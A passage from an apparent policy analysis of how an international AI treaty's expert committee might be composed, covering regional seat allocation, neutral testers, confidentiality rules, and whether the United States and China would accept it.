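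The hardest case is when experts from one rival country want to examine a system from the other. The United States is unlikely to let a Chinese expert see the internal tests of an American model, and China is unlikely to allow the reverse. If Americans examined only American systems and Chinese experts only Chinese ones, few would trust the results. Experts from countries without a frontier developer could examine both. India made a similar argument about radiation in 1955. At least three of the ten experts should therefore come from countries without a frontier developer. They would have to be good testers, and the treaty might need to pay for their training.

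An AI treaty would also need careful secrecy rules. POPRC has to protect confidential data, but the Stockholm Convention does not allow health and safety information to be treated as confidential. A similar rule for AI would stop companies from hiding a dangerous test result, but it could also force the committee to publish details that help someone misuse or copy the model. The committee could publish its conclusions and any dissent, as POPRC must when it recommends listing a chemical, and withhold the most sensitive evidence.

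**Acceptance by states without AI industries.** These states would probably like the regional committee best. It gives 24 of the 30 seats to groups other than Western Europe and Others, although China, Japan, South Korea and India could take most of Asia-Pacific's six. Africa would have only one seat fewer on the advanced-states committee, but governments might object more to the principle of reserving seats than to losing one. They might accept the two-tier committee if the reviewers had the power to stop a recommendation and some of the ten experts came from countries like theirs. There is little evidence that governments trust a committee's advice more when a compatriot sits on it, so the main benefit here is that more states might join the treaty.

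**Acceptance by the United States and China.** Neither the United States nor China would be sure of a seat on the regional committee. Both would probably win one, as large countries often do, but a government may not want to submit its most important industry to a committee on which it might have no seat. The advanced-states committee guarantees both countries seats, and the United States and the Soviet Union joined the IAEA on similar terms. But the other six states in the example are the United States and its allies, so China could reasonably complain of being outnumbered.

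China might also dislike the two-tier committee, since in the talks on the UN panel it stressed the primacy of member states. The American objection could be harder to meet, because the United States opposed having a UN panel at all, and dividing the seats differently would not address that.

If the United States and China did want a treaty, the two-tier committee looks the most promising option, with one change. Each country could have a permanent place among the 20 reviewers, counted against its own region's four. Both would be certain of a say without choosing the experts, and no other region would lose a seat. However, the other 28 states in Western Europe and Others would have only three reviewers between them, as would the other 53 in Asia-Pacific.
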